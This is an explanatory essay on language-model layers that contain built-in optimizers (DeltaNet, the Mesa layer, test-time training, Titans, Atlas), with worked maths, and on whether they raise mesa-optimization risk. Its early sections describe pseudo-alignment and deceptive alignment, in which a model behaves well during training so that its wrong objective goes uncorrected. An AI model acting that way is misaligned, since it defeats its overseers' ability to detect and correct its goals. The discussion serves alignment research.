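# Layers with built-in in-context optimizers and the risk of mesa-optimization

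## Mesa-optimization and layers that optimize as they read

Mesa-optimization occurs when a training process produces a model that itself runs an optimization process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and raised the concern that the optimizer inside the model may work towards an objective that nobody chose. The concern was mostly about optimizers that arise without anyone intending them. For quite different reasons, other researchers have started to build small optimizers into language models on purpose. Their layers treat the text so far as a small data set and fit a model to it at every token (a word or piece of a word). One of these designs is called the Mesa layer.

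Does building optimizers into a network's layers reduce or increase the mesa-optimization risk described in 2019? And can studying a designed optimizer, whose loss function is written in the source code, help us understand one that arises by itself? Both questions require some background on how networks learn during training and how they continue to learn afterwards.

### Optimizers that come out of training

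A neural network computes its output using weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it. A training process, usually gradient descent, sets these weights. It measures the network's error on some examples with a loss function, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimizer, and the base objective is their term for the loss or reward it uses to select weights. For a language model in its main phase of training, the base objective is accuracy in predicting the next token.

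The result of this selection might be an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, though how strictly to read this definition is disputed. A system can produce good results without meeting it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. An ordinary image classifier is much like the bottle cap in this respect. Hubinger and colleagues would call a network a mesa-optimizer if it generates several plans, predicts the outcome of each and outputs the one that scores best. The prefix comes from a word they give as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*. The criterion by which a mesa-optimizer ranks its possible outputs is the mesa-objective.

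The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to a whole network that runs an optimization algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a little agent inside the network. A mesa-optimizer is emergent if training produced it without a designer building it in.

Gradient descent might produce a mesa-optimizer when a task is too complex for simple rules. A few rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but chess has far too many positions for that. The best chess programs of 2019 relied on a hand-written search procedure guided by learned heuristics, and a network that learned to play well without one would plausibly have to learn something like search itself. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more varied the situations a network faces, the more it gains from working out answers on the spot. A search procedure is also more compact than a long list of rules of thumb, and training tends to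 favour simple solutions. They offered all this as hypothesis, and added that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

If training does produce a mesa-optimizer, nobody writes its objective directly. Programmers write only the base objective, and the base optimizer scores only the network's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. In every training maze the doors happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may use the skills it learned in training to reach the red objects.

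An agent that heads for the red objects is pseudo-aligned because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not on new data. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if the agreement also holds on new data. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective capture what the programmers wanted.

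In pseudo-alignment, unlike an ordinary failure, the model remains capable but pursues the wrong objective. Evan Hubinger explained this on the podcast AXRP with a variant of the maze example. A green arrow marks the exit in the small mazes used for training, but stands at a random place in the middle of the larger mazes that come later. A model might get lost in the larger mazes. Or it might navigate expertly to the arrow, and no amount of watching it in the small mazes would have revealed the problem. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, where a model with the wrong objective behaves well in training to keep the training process from changing that objective.

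### Learning with the weights fixed

A network's training normally ends before anyone uses it, and its weights then stay fixed. Large language models nevertheless get better at tasks within a single input. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that lists a few Chinese words with their English translations, followed by a new Chinese word to translate. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this kind of improvement, which comes from examples in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. In the experiments of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, the input typically held 10 to 100 examples, and larger models gained more from them.

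One possible explanation for how a network with fixed weights can learn is that its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads, contain a small model, and that processing each further example amounts to training this model. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) independently tested this idea on small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Both used linear regression, as *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) had done shortly before. The network sees pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, and must then predict the output for a new input. Each sequence has a new rule, so memorizing old ones doesn't help.

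Akyürek and colleagues found that the trained transformers made nearly the same predictions as textbook methods, including gradient descent and exact least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that makes one simplified layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. They then found that training produced either equivalent weights or a layer that behaved very similarly. They called their trained networks mesa-optimizers, citing the 2019 definition. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) later reported, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, an inner learner of the same general kind in transformers trained only to predict the next element of a sequence, which is closer to how developers train language models.

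"Something like gradient descent" is about as precise a description as the evidence supports. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method instead, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Full-sized language models may work differently still. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) cites evidence that their in-context learning does not always resemble standard learning algorithms.

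### Keys, values, queries and fast weights

The layers with built-in optimizers grew out of attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers), called the query, key and value, by multiplying the token's current representation by three trained matrices. The query is like a search request, the key is like the label on a file, and the value is like the file's contents. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and turns the degrees of match into weights that add up to one. Its output is the weighted average of the values. In "Maria dropped the cup and it broke", the query of "it" could closely match the key of "cup", which would add information about the cup to the representation of "it".

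A transformer has to keep all these keys and values, so its memory use and the work for each new token grow with the length of the text. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that a layer can avoid this by leaving out the softmax, the function that sharpens the match scores and makes them add up to one. The layer can then combine each key with its value as they arrive, add the result to a single table of fixed size, and multiply the query by that table. The output is identical to that of attention without the softmax, but retrieval is less sharp than with it, and plain layers of this kind perform much worse than standard attention in practice.

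Such a table is a set of weights. It turns a query into an output just as a one-layer network turns an input into an output, but it starts empty with each new sequence and changes at every token. These are called fast weights because the network rewrites them while it reads a sequence, in contrast to the trained weights, which are slow. In the early 1990s, before the transformer existed, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that one network should learn to program the weights of another. Irie and Gershman treat a family of recent language-model layers as descendants of that proposal.

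If we treat the fast weights as a small model, the keys are its training inputs, the values are its targets, and the query is a test input. Von Oswald and colleagues spelled out this interpretation in 2023.

### Building the optimizer in

Adding up keys and values is a crude way to train a model, because it ignores what the table already returns for a given key. A layer with a built-in optimizer replaces this addition with a proper fitting procedure. The layer's inner objective is a loss function that measures how far the small model's predictions are from the values. The designer picks this loss and a method for reducing it as each token arrives.

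The designs differ in how much fitting they do. DeltaNet uses the delta rule: it predicts the latest value from the latest key and takes one gradient step to reduce the error. At every token, the Mesa layer finds the linear model that best fits the whole context so far, with a mild penalty on large weights. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes test-time-training layers whose fast weights can be those of a small neural network, trained by gradient steps as the sequence comes in. Titans, a related design, adds momentum, so earlier gradients continue to influence later steps.

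The Mesa layer came directly out of the work on emergent optimizers. Von Oswald and colleagues reported that ordinary transformers needed a stack of layers to approach the least-squares solution to their test problems, so they designed a single layer that reaches it. Efficiency was another motive, and the main one for most of the other designs. Fast weights take up a fixed amount of memory however long the text is, and a better fitting procedure makes better use of that memory. The work later moved beyond toy problems. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with Mesa layers at sizes of up to a billion parameters, which is still small by commercial standards.

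These networks still undergo ordinary training. Sun and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, which adjusts the fast weights during reading, from an outer loop, in which the base optimizer trains everything else, including the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. So although the designer specifies that the small model will predict values from keys, training determines what the keys and values contain.

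### What building it in might change

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coded optimization might reduce the risk of mesa-optimization. A network that already has a strong optimizer built in gains less from developing another, and the designer may be able to specify the mesa-objective, or at least train it directly. They also noted that an objective learned from training data can still be interpreted in several ways outside that data. But their examples were optimizers such as tree search over the moves of a game. Layers that fit small models to a stretch of text do something more limited, so the argument may not apply to them.

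Layers with built-in optimizers might make learned optimization more transparent and its objective more constrained. An optimizer with a known location, loss and procedure should be easier to examine than one that gradient descent has spread over a stack of layers, and von Oswald and colleagues suggested that replacing a chain of layers with a single layer makes a network more interpretable. But training still chooses the keys and values, which limits both benefits. It's also unclear whether the rest of the network, which isn't specified in this way, would stop developing its own optimization.

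The layers might even make matters worse by adding learners with unintended objectives. Each one keeps learning after deployment from whatever text a user supplies, and the loss it reduces is not the base objective. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, a network of only 125 million parameters has twelve of these layers. If one unplanned optimizer is a problem for inner alignment, each of these planned ones could be another place for an objective to go wrong. But predicting values from keys may be too limited a task to support anything worth calling a goal, in which case the layers would not add to the problem.

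It is hard to establish whether a large language model contains an emergent mesa-optimizer, but anyone with the code can build a network around a Mesa layer and study it. Von Oswald and colleagues used the layer partly to gather evidence about ordinary transformers. They reasoned that if these transformers solve least-squares problems internally, a layer that solves such problems outright should improve them. How much we can learn about an emergent optimizer from a designed one depends on how similar the two are. The inner learners in the 2022 and 2023 experiments fit linear models to sequences of numbers, whereas the agent in the maze with the red doors picks a destination and finds a way there.

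## What the layers compute at every token

We need to know what a designed optimizer optimizes before we can compare it with something like the agent in the maze. Nearly all of these layers have an inner objective, an update rule that changes the fast weights as each token arrives, and a read-out that applies the updated fast weights to the query.

At position $t$, the layer uses its three trained matrices to compute a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from the current token. In the simpler layers, the fast weights form a single matrix $\Phi_t$, which starts at zero. The matrix's prediction for a key $k$ is $\Phi_t k$, and the layer's output is $o_t = \Phi_t q_t$. Real layers run several copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel, and the formulas below describe one head.

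It helps to apply one small example to each layer in the family, using single numbers as keys, values and queries. The context pairs key 1 with value 2 and key 2 with value 4, and the query is 3. Each value is twice its key, so a layer that had learned this rule would output 6.

### Linear attention

Linear attention (attention without the softmax) has the update

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

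Multiplying the matrix $v_t k_t^\top$ by a query gives a multiple of $v_t$, which is larger when the query matches $k_t$ more closely. The number $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the layer writes the new pair.

This update is one step of gradient descent on the loss $-v_t^\top \Phi k_t$. The loss is the negative dot product of the value and its prediction, so it falls as the prediction points more in the value's direction. Its gradient with respect to $\Phi$ is $-v_t k_t^\top$, and a step of size $\beta_t$ against the gradient gives the update above. Strangely for a loss, it has no minimum. Doubling a prediction that points the right way lowers the loss further, even if the prediction was already correct.

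*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same update also follows from the squared error if every token's gradient is measured at the starting weights instead of the current ones. If the starting weights are zero and the step size is constant, linear attention amounts to a single gradient step on the squared error of the whole context.

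In the example, with a step of 0.1, the fast weight is $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0$. The query is 3, so the output is 3.0, half of what it should be.

Most modern versions add a forget gate $\gamma_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old table before each addition:

$$\Phi_t = \gamma_t \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

This adds a term to the loss that penalizes large fast weights. The layer computes both $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token using trained weights, so it can learn to write some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues treat Mamba 2, a popular alternative to attention, as a layer of this type.

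Forgetting helps because the table has limited room. If keys have 128 entries, at most 128 of them can be mutually perpendicular. With more keys than that, some must overlap, so reading out one value also brings in parts of others.

### DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet

DeltaNet changes the loss to half the squared error on the latest pair, $\frac{1}{2}\|v_t - \Phi k_t\|^2$, and measures the gradient at the current fast weights. One step gives the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960:

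$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - \Phi_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top.$$

The delta rule differs from linear attention only in the bracketed term. It writes the error, which is the value minus what the table already returns for that key, whereas linear attention writes the value itself. If the table already returns the right value, the table doesn't change.

Suppose the key has length one, as it does in the DeltaNet layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained. After the update, the table returns for that key $1-\beta_t$ times what it returned before, plus $\beta_t$ times the new value. With $\beta_t = 1$, the new value replaces the old one. The layer can therefore correct an entry, such as the day of a meeting that has moved to Tuesday, while linear attention would return the sum of the values for both days.

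In the example with step 0.1, the first pair moves the fast weight from 0 to 0.2. With that weight, the prediction for the second key is 0.4, an error of 3.6, so the fast weight rises by $0.1 \times 3.6 \times 2 = 0.72$ to 0.92. The output is $0.92 \times 3 = 2.76$, slightly worse than linear attention, because the fast weight was still too low and error correction made the second write smaller.

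Gated DeltaNet adds the forget gate. It first shrinks the whole table by $\gamma_t$ and then takes one delta-rule step from there:

$$\Phi_t = \gamma_t \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - \gamma_t \Phi_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top.$$

The gate lets the layer clear old material generally, for instance when the topic changes, while the delta rule overwrites the table's entry for one key.

### The Mesa layer

DeltaNet's loss covers only the latest pair, and a step that fits this pair can spoil the fit to earlier ones. The Mesa layer's inner objective covers every pair so far. Leaving out forgetting for the moment, it is

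$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi \Lambda \Phi^\top).$$

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the fast weights small. $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are positive and learned during training. If those entries all equal $\lambda$, the penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $\Phi$.

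This function is quadratic in $\Phi$ and curves upwards in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum, where its gradient is zero:

$$\Phi\Lambda - \sum_{i=1}^{t} (v_i - \Phi k_i)k_i^\top = 0.$$

Moving the terms that contain $\Phi$ to one side gives

$$\Phi\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top + \Lambda\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top.$$

Write $H_t$ for the sum of the $k_i k_i^\top$ and $G_t$ for the sum of the $v_i k_i^\top$. The matrix $H_t + \Lambda$ always has an inverse, because $H_t$ has no negative eigenvalues and those of $\Lambda$ are all positive. The best fast weights and the output are therefore

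$$\Phi_t = G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}, \qquad o_t = G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t.$$

$G_t$ is the matrix that linear attention keeps. $H_t$ is new and records which directions the keys have pointed in and how strongly. Neither matrix grows with the text, so the layer can fit a linear model to the whole context without storing it. This works only because the model's squared error is quadratic in its weights, so the two running sums contain everything needed to find the solution.

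In the example, $G = 10$ and $H = 1 + 4 = 5$. With a regularizer of 1, the fast weight is $10/6 \approx 1.67$ and the output is 5.0. The output is below 6.0 only because the regularizer pulls the fast weight towards zero. A regularizer of 0.25 would give an output of about 5.7.

The formula also shows how the Mesa layer relates to its simpler relatives. If $\Lambda$ is very large, it swamps $H_t$, and the layer becomes linear attention with a rescaled query. And we can rewrite the solution as an update to the previous fast weights:

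$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + (v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}.$$

This is the delta rule with a matrix in place of the step size $\beta_t$. The layer takes small steps in directions where many keys have already appeared and large steps in new directions. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore describe the Mesa layer as a second-order learner, which uses the curvature of the loss, and DeltaNet as a first-order learner, which uses only the slope. They add that the Mesa layer can store a new association after one presentation, while DeltaNet generally needs several.

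Repeating the same two pairs makes the differences easier to see. The table shows the output for query 3 after several passes over them, with the same settings as before.

| Passes | Linear attention (step 0.1) | Delta rule (step 0.1) | Mesa layer (regularizer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.76 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 4.25 | 5.45 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 5.06 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 30.00 | 5.99 | 5.88 |

Linear attention passes the right answer, 6, and keeps going because its loss has no minimum. The delta rule converges on 6. The Mesa layer is close to 6 from the start, but by the tenth pass the delta rule is closer, because the penalty still has some effect on the Mesa layer's answer.

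The delta rule's output also depends on the step size. With a step of 0.25, it outputs exactly 6 after a single pass. But a step that large removes all the error on the second pair, so the result depends on that pair alone. Any mistake in that pair's value would go straight into the output, whereas the Mesa layer averages over all the pairs so far.

### How the Mesa layer solves its problem

A closed form isn't yet a practical method. Computing a matrix inverse from scratch at every token, in every head of every layer, would be very slow. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues avoided this with a recursion. Each new token changes $H_t$ only by adding $k_t k_t^\top$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the effect of such an addition on the inverse. Writing $R_t$ for $(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}$,

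$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1}k_t k_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1} k_t}, \qquad R_0 = \Lambda^{-1}.$$

In the example, $R$ goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6, and $10 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 3$ is 5.0, as before. This method, recursive least squares, is exact and adds only a few multiplications per token.

This scheme has two problems. The first is that it handles forgetting badly. A forget gate multiplies the old $H$ by $\gamma_t$, which divides the old inverse by $\gamma_t$, so the inverse grows at every token in any direction where no new keys arrive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would grow nearly 200-fold over 50 tokens. The regularizer would normally limit this growth, but here $\Lambda$ enters only through the starting value $R_0$, so the forget gate decays it along with the data.

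The other problem is speed. Each $R_t$ depends on the one before, so the layer must process a training text one token at a time, but training chips are fast only when they can do many multiplications at once. Von Oswald and colleagues report that the 2023 layer was already ten times slower to train at about 400 million parameters. They also report about 23% higher perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token), which they attribute to the layer's lack of forget gates.

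*MesaNet* therefore stops computing the inverse. The output needs only the vector $(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}q_t$, which is the solution $x$ of the linear equations

$$(H_t + \Lambda)\,x = q_t.$$

In the example, the equation is $6x = 3$, so $x = 0.5$, and multiplying by $G = 10$ gives 5.0 again. The layer then behaves like linear attention with $x$ as a corrected query.

To find $x$, MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure from the 1950s. It goes roughly like this:

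- Start with a rough guess for $x$ and compute the residual, the difference between $q_t$ and $(H_t + \Lambda)x$.
- Move $x$ along a search direction, which at first is the residual itself, by the distance that reduces the error most.
- Compute the new residual and choose a new direction that doesn't undo the progress already made.
- Stop when the residual is small enough or the allowed number of steps runs out.

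This handles forgetting because the layer stores $G_t$ and $H_t$ rather than an inverse. The layer scales both down by $\gamma_t$ at each token but adds $\Lambda$ at full strength every time it solves the equations, so they have a well-behaved solution however much the layer has forgotten.

The conjugate gradient method also allows parallel training. Nearly all the computation in each step is multiplying $H_t$ by the search direction $p$, and this product is a sum of terms $k_i(k_i^\top p)$, which is linear attention with keys in place of values. Existing fast software for linear attention splits a text into chunks and computes all the positions in a chunk together, so MesaNet could reuse it to solve the equations for many tokens at once.

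With $n$ solver steps, the layer needs roughly $n$ times as many operations as linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues used 30 steps for most experiments, but found that a stopping rule gave equally good predictions with about nine steps on average. Some heads need many more steps than others. In almost every layer, the equations for one or two heads get harder to solve as the text gets longer.

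So the Mesa layer finds the best fit only to within the solver's tolerance. Long runs of the same token, such as blank spaces in computer code, repeatedly add the same matrix to $H_t$, which made the solver unstable when the layer forgot almost nothing. To keep it stable, von Oswald and colleagues capped the forget gate slightly below 1 and kept the entries of $\Lambda$ from falling below 0.25.

### Small neural networks as fast weights

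Everything so far assumes that a matrix can capture the relation between keys and values. Test-time-training layers drop this assumption. Their fast weights $W$ are those of a small model $g$, typically a neural network with one hidden layer, and they train it on the same kind of problem:

$$\ell_t(W) = \|g(k_t; W) - v_t\|^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \beta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = g(q_t; W_t).$$

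If $g$ is just a matrix, this is DeltaNet again. With a hidden layer, the model can fit curved relations that no matrix could, at least in principle. (Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, show how to rewrite even these layers as a form of linear attention.)

These layers have a more powerful inner model than the Mesa layer, but they optimize it less thoroughly. The squared error is no longer quadratic in the fast weights, so two running sums can't summarize the whole context for an exact solution, and the designer has to use gradient steps instead.

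Taking one gradient step per token would also be slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. The usual remedy is to divide the text into batches, compute the gradients for all tokens in a batch with the same fast weights, and then take one step with their average. Tandon and colleagues tried batches of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and found that the larger ones made predictions clearly worse. They also found that batches below this range used the hardware poorly and made training unstable. Because the fast weights don't change within a batch, they hold no information about its earlier tokens. The layer is therefore usually combined with sliding-window attention, which is attention restricted to the most recent stretch of text.

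The read-out matters less than we might expect. Tandon and colleagues removed the separate query and used the model's prediction from the key, made before the update, as the layer's output. The test loss of a 760-million-parameter model rose only from 2.818 to 2.819.

**Titans.** Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, keep the squared-error loss but improve the optimizer:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \beta_t \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t) W_{t-1} + S_t.$$

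The momentum $S_t$ is a running total of past steps in which older steps fade at a rate set by $\eta_t$. The forget gate $\alpha_t$ sets how much of its existing contents the memory discards, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The network computes all three coefficients from the current token, as it does the gates in the simpler layers. The result is gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, which is close to how engineers train whole networks.

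Behrouz and colleagues explain momentum in terms of surprise, their name for the size of the gradient. A surprising passage produces a few large gradients, but the gradient may then become tiny while the text is still important. Momentum keeps the memory changing for a while after the surprise. In our example, with a single number as the fast weight, half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, adding momentum with $\eta = 0.5$ would raise the delta rule's output from 2.76 to 3.06, because half of the first update carries over into the second.

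*Titans* tests three ways of connecting this memory to the rest of the network. The memory can supply extra context for attention to read, run beside attention with a gate that combines the two, or sit below attention as its own layer. In the first arrangement, the memory trains on attention's output, so attention affects what gets stored. Reproducing the results has been hard. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the original came without code and did not fully specify several design choices.

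**Atlas.** Titans, like DeltaNet, computes its loss on new tokens only. *ATLAS* (2025) presents a follow-up whose inner objective covers the last $c$ tokens:

$$L_t(W) = \sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t} \zeta_{ti}\,\|v_i - g(k_i; W)\|^2.$$

The weights $\zeta_{ti}$ let older errors within the window count for less. Atlas therefore resembles a Mesa layer with a sliding window, except that its inner model can also be a neural network. The window is partly there to save memory. When $g$ is a neural network, the layer has to store the keys and values used in its loss, and storing all of them would make memory grow with the length of the text, which these designs were meant to avoid. *ATLAS* also justifies the window on the grounds that fitting the earlier part of a long text may hurt if the subject changes halfway through.

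Atlas also uses a stronger update. It adds up gradients with momentum, then applies a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration to even out the size of the change in different directions. Muon, an optimizer for training whole networks, uses the same step. At each token, Atlas takes one improved step towards the minimum of its objective, while the Mesa layer fully minimizes its own.

### End-to-end test-time training

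In every layer so far, the inner problem is to predict values from keys. Solving it helps the network predict the next token only if training has produced suitable keys and values. Tandon and colleagues drop this intermediate problem and use the next-token prediction loss at the end of the network as the inner loss. The network takes gradient steps on this loss as it reads.

They introduce the idea with a toy network, a transformer without attention. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. If it also trains while it reads, it predicts the second token from the first, compares the prediction with the actual second token and takes a gradient step on the error. The weights then store some information about the first two tokens, so they serve as a memory.

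Updating a normally trained network in this way barely helped, because ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well as they are, not to improve quickly with further training. Tandon and colleagues therefore used meta-learning. During training, they let the network update itself on each text, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce that loss. This requires differentiating through the network's own gradient steps. On 128-token test sequences, the resulting network without attention did almost as well as one with full attention.

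The full-sized version starts from a transformer with sliding-window attention over about 8,000 tokens and takes one inner gradient step about every 1,000 tokens. The only weights that change during reading are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network. Each block in that quarter also gets a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the network learned in training. The inner problem needs no keys, values or separate read-out of its own, because the network continues with its updated weights.

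This makes it an exception among layers with built-in optimizers, and arguably not a layer at all. A network with ordinary test-time-training layers contains many separate learners, each solving its own small regression problem. This design has one learner spread over a quarter of the network, and its inner objective has the same form as the base objective. The base optimizer lowers the loss averaged over many texts, while the inner steps lower it on the one text the network is processing. That text can include the network's own output, because once the network has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them too.

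Changing the loss used in test-time training seems to matter more than the other changes. In the 760-million-parameter comparison, on texts of about 8,000 tokens, sliding-window attention alone had a test loss of 2.827. Adding test-time training on keys and values lowered it to about 2.819, switching to the next-token loss lowered it to 2.806, and the remaining modifications lowered it to 2.805. All of these differences are small, and Tandon and colleagues treat the last one, 0.001, as too small to be statistically significant.

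Fast weights don't give the network a reliable memory for details. In one test, models had to find a pass-key hidden in a text of about 128,000 tokens. Full attention succeeded 99% of the time, end-to-end test-time training 6% and Gated DeltaNet 7%. Fast weights of any kind compress their input, and an arbitrary string of digits like the pass-key doesn't compress well.

### Which released models use them

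The simpler layers have seen the most use outside the laboratory. Tandon and colleagues cite Kimi Linear, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a large-scale test of Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Linear combines these layers with attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next reportedly uses gated delta-rule layers too. Tandon and colleagues also cite NVIDIA's Nemotron-H model family as a large-scale test of Mamba 2, which is in effect linear attention with a forget gate.

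The published results for the more ambitious optimizers come from much smaller research models. Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans with up to 760 million parameters, von Oswald and colleagues trained Mesa-layer models with up to about a billion, and the largest model in the end-to-end experiments had three billion.

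## Whether a built-in optimizer counts as a mesa-optimizer

A layer that minimizes a loss at every token is an optimizer in the everyday sense. It is harder to say whether a network built from such layers is a mesa-optimizer, because the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires that the system search, explicitly represent the objective it searches by, and have been found by a base optimizer.

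These conditions can be interpreted in different ways. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, which presents part of the 2019 work online, acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. Ordinary trained networks are also hard to judge because we don't know exactly what they compute, but we do know what the built-in layers compute, so any remaining disagreement about them is about the definition.

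### Do the layers search?

Hubinger and colleagues use "search" broadly enough to cover learning algorithms, which they count as optimizers because these move through possible settings of a network's weights and improve them. Gradient descent typically holds only one setting at a time, rather than comparing several options side by side as a chess program does with possible moves. If gradient descent is a search, then a test-time-training layer also searches when it adjusts its fast weights. So does DeltaNet, even though it takes a single step per token and each step concerns a different key-value pair. Ordinary training also moves on to new examples at each step.

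Linear attention is a doubtful case. Its update is also a gradient step, but the gradient doesn't depend on the current fast weights, so the layer writes the same thing whatever they already store and however accurate their output is. That is why its output overshot the right answer in the earlier example.

The Mesa layer is stranger, because there are two ways to compute it and only one of them looks like a search. Suppose the context pairs the key (1, 0) with the value 2 and the key (1, 1) with the value 3. The regularizer is 1, the layer forgets nothing, and the query is (1, 0). The two running sums are then

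$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H + \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 2023 version of the layer keeps the inverse of $H + \Lambda$ up to date with a fixed formula. After the second token, the inverse is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying it by the query gives the corrected query (0.4, −0.2), and multiplying that by $G$ gives the output, 1.4. The layer calculates the corrected query without trying out guesses, much as a pocket calculator adds up a column of figures.

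*MesaNet* uses the conjugate gradient method to find the same corrected query $x$. Solving $(H + \Lambda)x = q$ is equivalent to minimizing

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top (H+\Lambda)x - q^\top x,$$

because the gradient of $f$ is $(H+\Lambda)x - q$, which is zero exactly at the solution. If the solver starts from zero, it produces these guesses:

| Guess for $x$ | $f(x)$ | Output $Gx$ |
|---|---|---|
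| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.33, 0) | −0.167 | 1.67 |
| (0.4, −0.2) | −0.200 | 1.40 |

Each guess at the corrected query scores better than the one before, and the last is exact. This process is a search by the same standard that makes gradient descent one. But it searches only through corrected queries, and the fast weights, which the layer's inner objective scores, don't appear in it.

The strict definition therefore classifies two programs with the same output differently. Whether this matters depends on why the definition concerns a system's inner workings. On AXRP, Hubinger gave two reasons for preferring it to behavioural definitions such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. First, training favours some internal structures over others, so we can't estimate how likely it is to produce an optimizer without knowing what one looks like inside. Second, a model with an internal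 objective and a model with a collection of heuristics can behave identically in training and then differ on new data.

Neither reason distinguishes the two versions of the Mesa layer. A designer wrote both, so we don't need to estimate how likely training was to produce them. As long as the layer forgets nothing and the solver runs to the end, both versions compute the same function on every input, not just on the training data, so a network would be equally dangerous with either one.

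This is a reason not to put much weight on the search condition when judging the layers. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for what worried them. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* claims that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search.

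### Where is the objective?

Designers can derive all these layers from a loss function, but the finished program often doesn't compute the loss. DeltaNet computes the error $v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t$ and multiplies it by the key, but never computes the squared error. We can derive linear attention by taking a gradient step on the negative dot product, or by removing the softmax from attention without using a loss. The code is the same either way, so it would be odd if one derivation gave the layer an explicit objective and the other didn't.

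If "explicitly represented" means that the running program contains the objective as something it can evaluate, DeltaNet and the recursive Mesa layer do not meet the definition. The conjugate gradient version is a borderline case, since it computes the gradient of $f$ but can do so without computing $f$ itself. A test-time-training layer can meet the definition, because its engineers may write the loss as a separate function and use automatic differentiation software to derive the gradient from that code. End-to-end test-time training also meets it, since its inner steps reduce the network's loss on the actual next token.

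On a less strict reading, the condition requires only that parts of the program correspond to parts of the objective. DeltaNet and both versions of the Mesa layer meet this condition because they have targets (the values) and predictions to compare with them. The Mesa layer also stores its penalty as a separate set of numbers.

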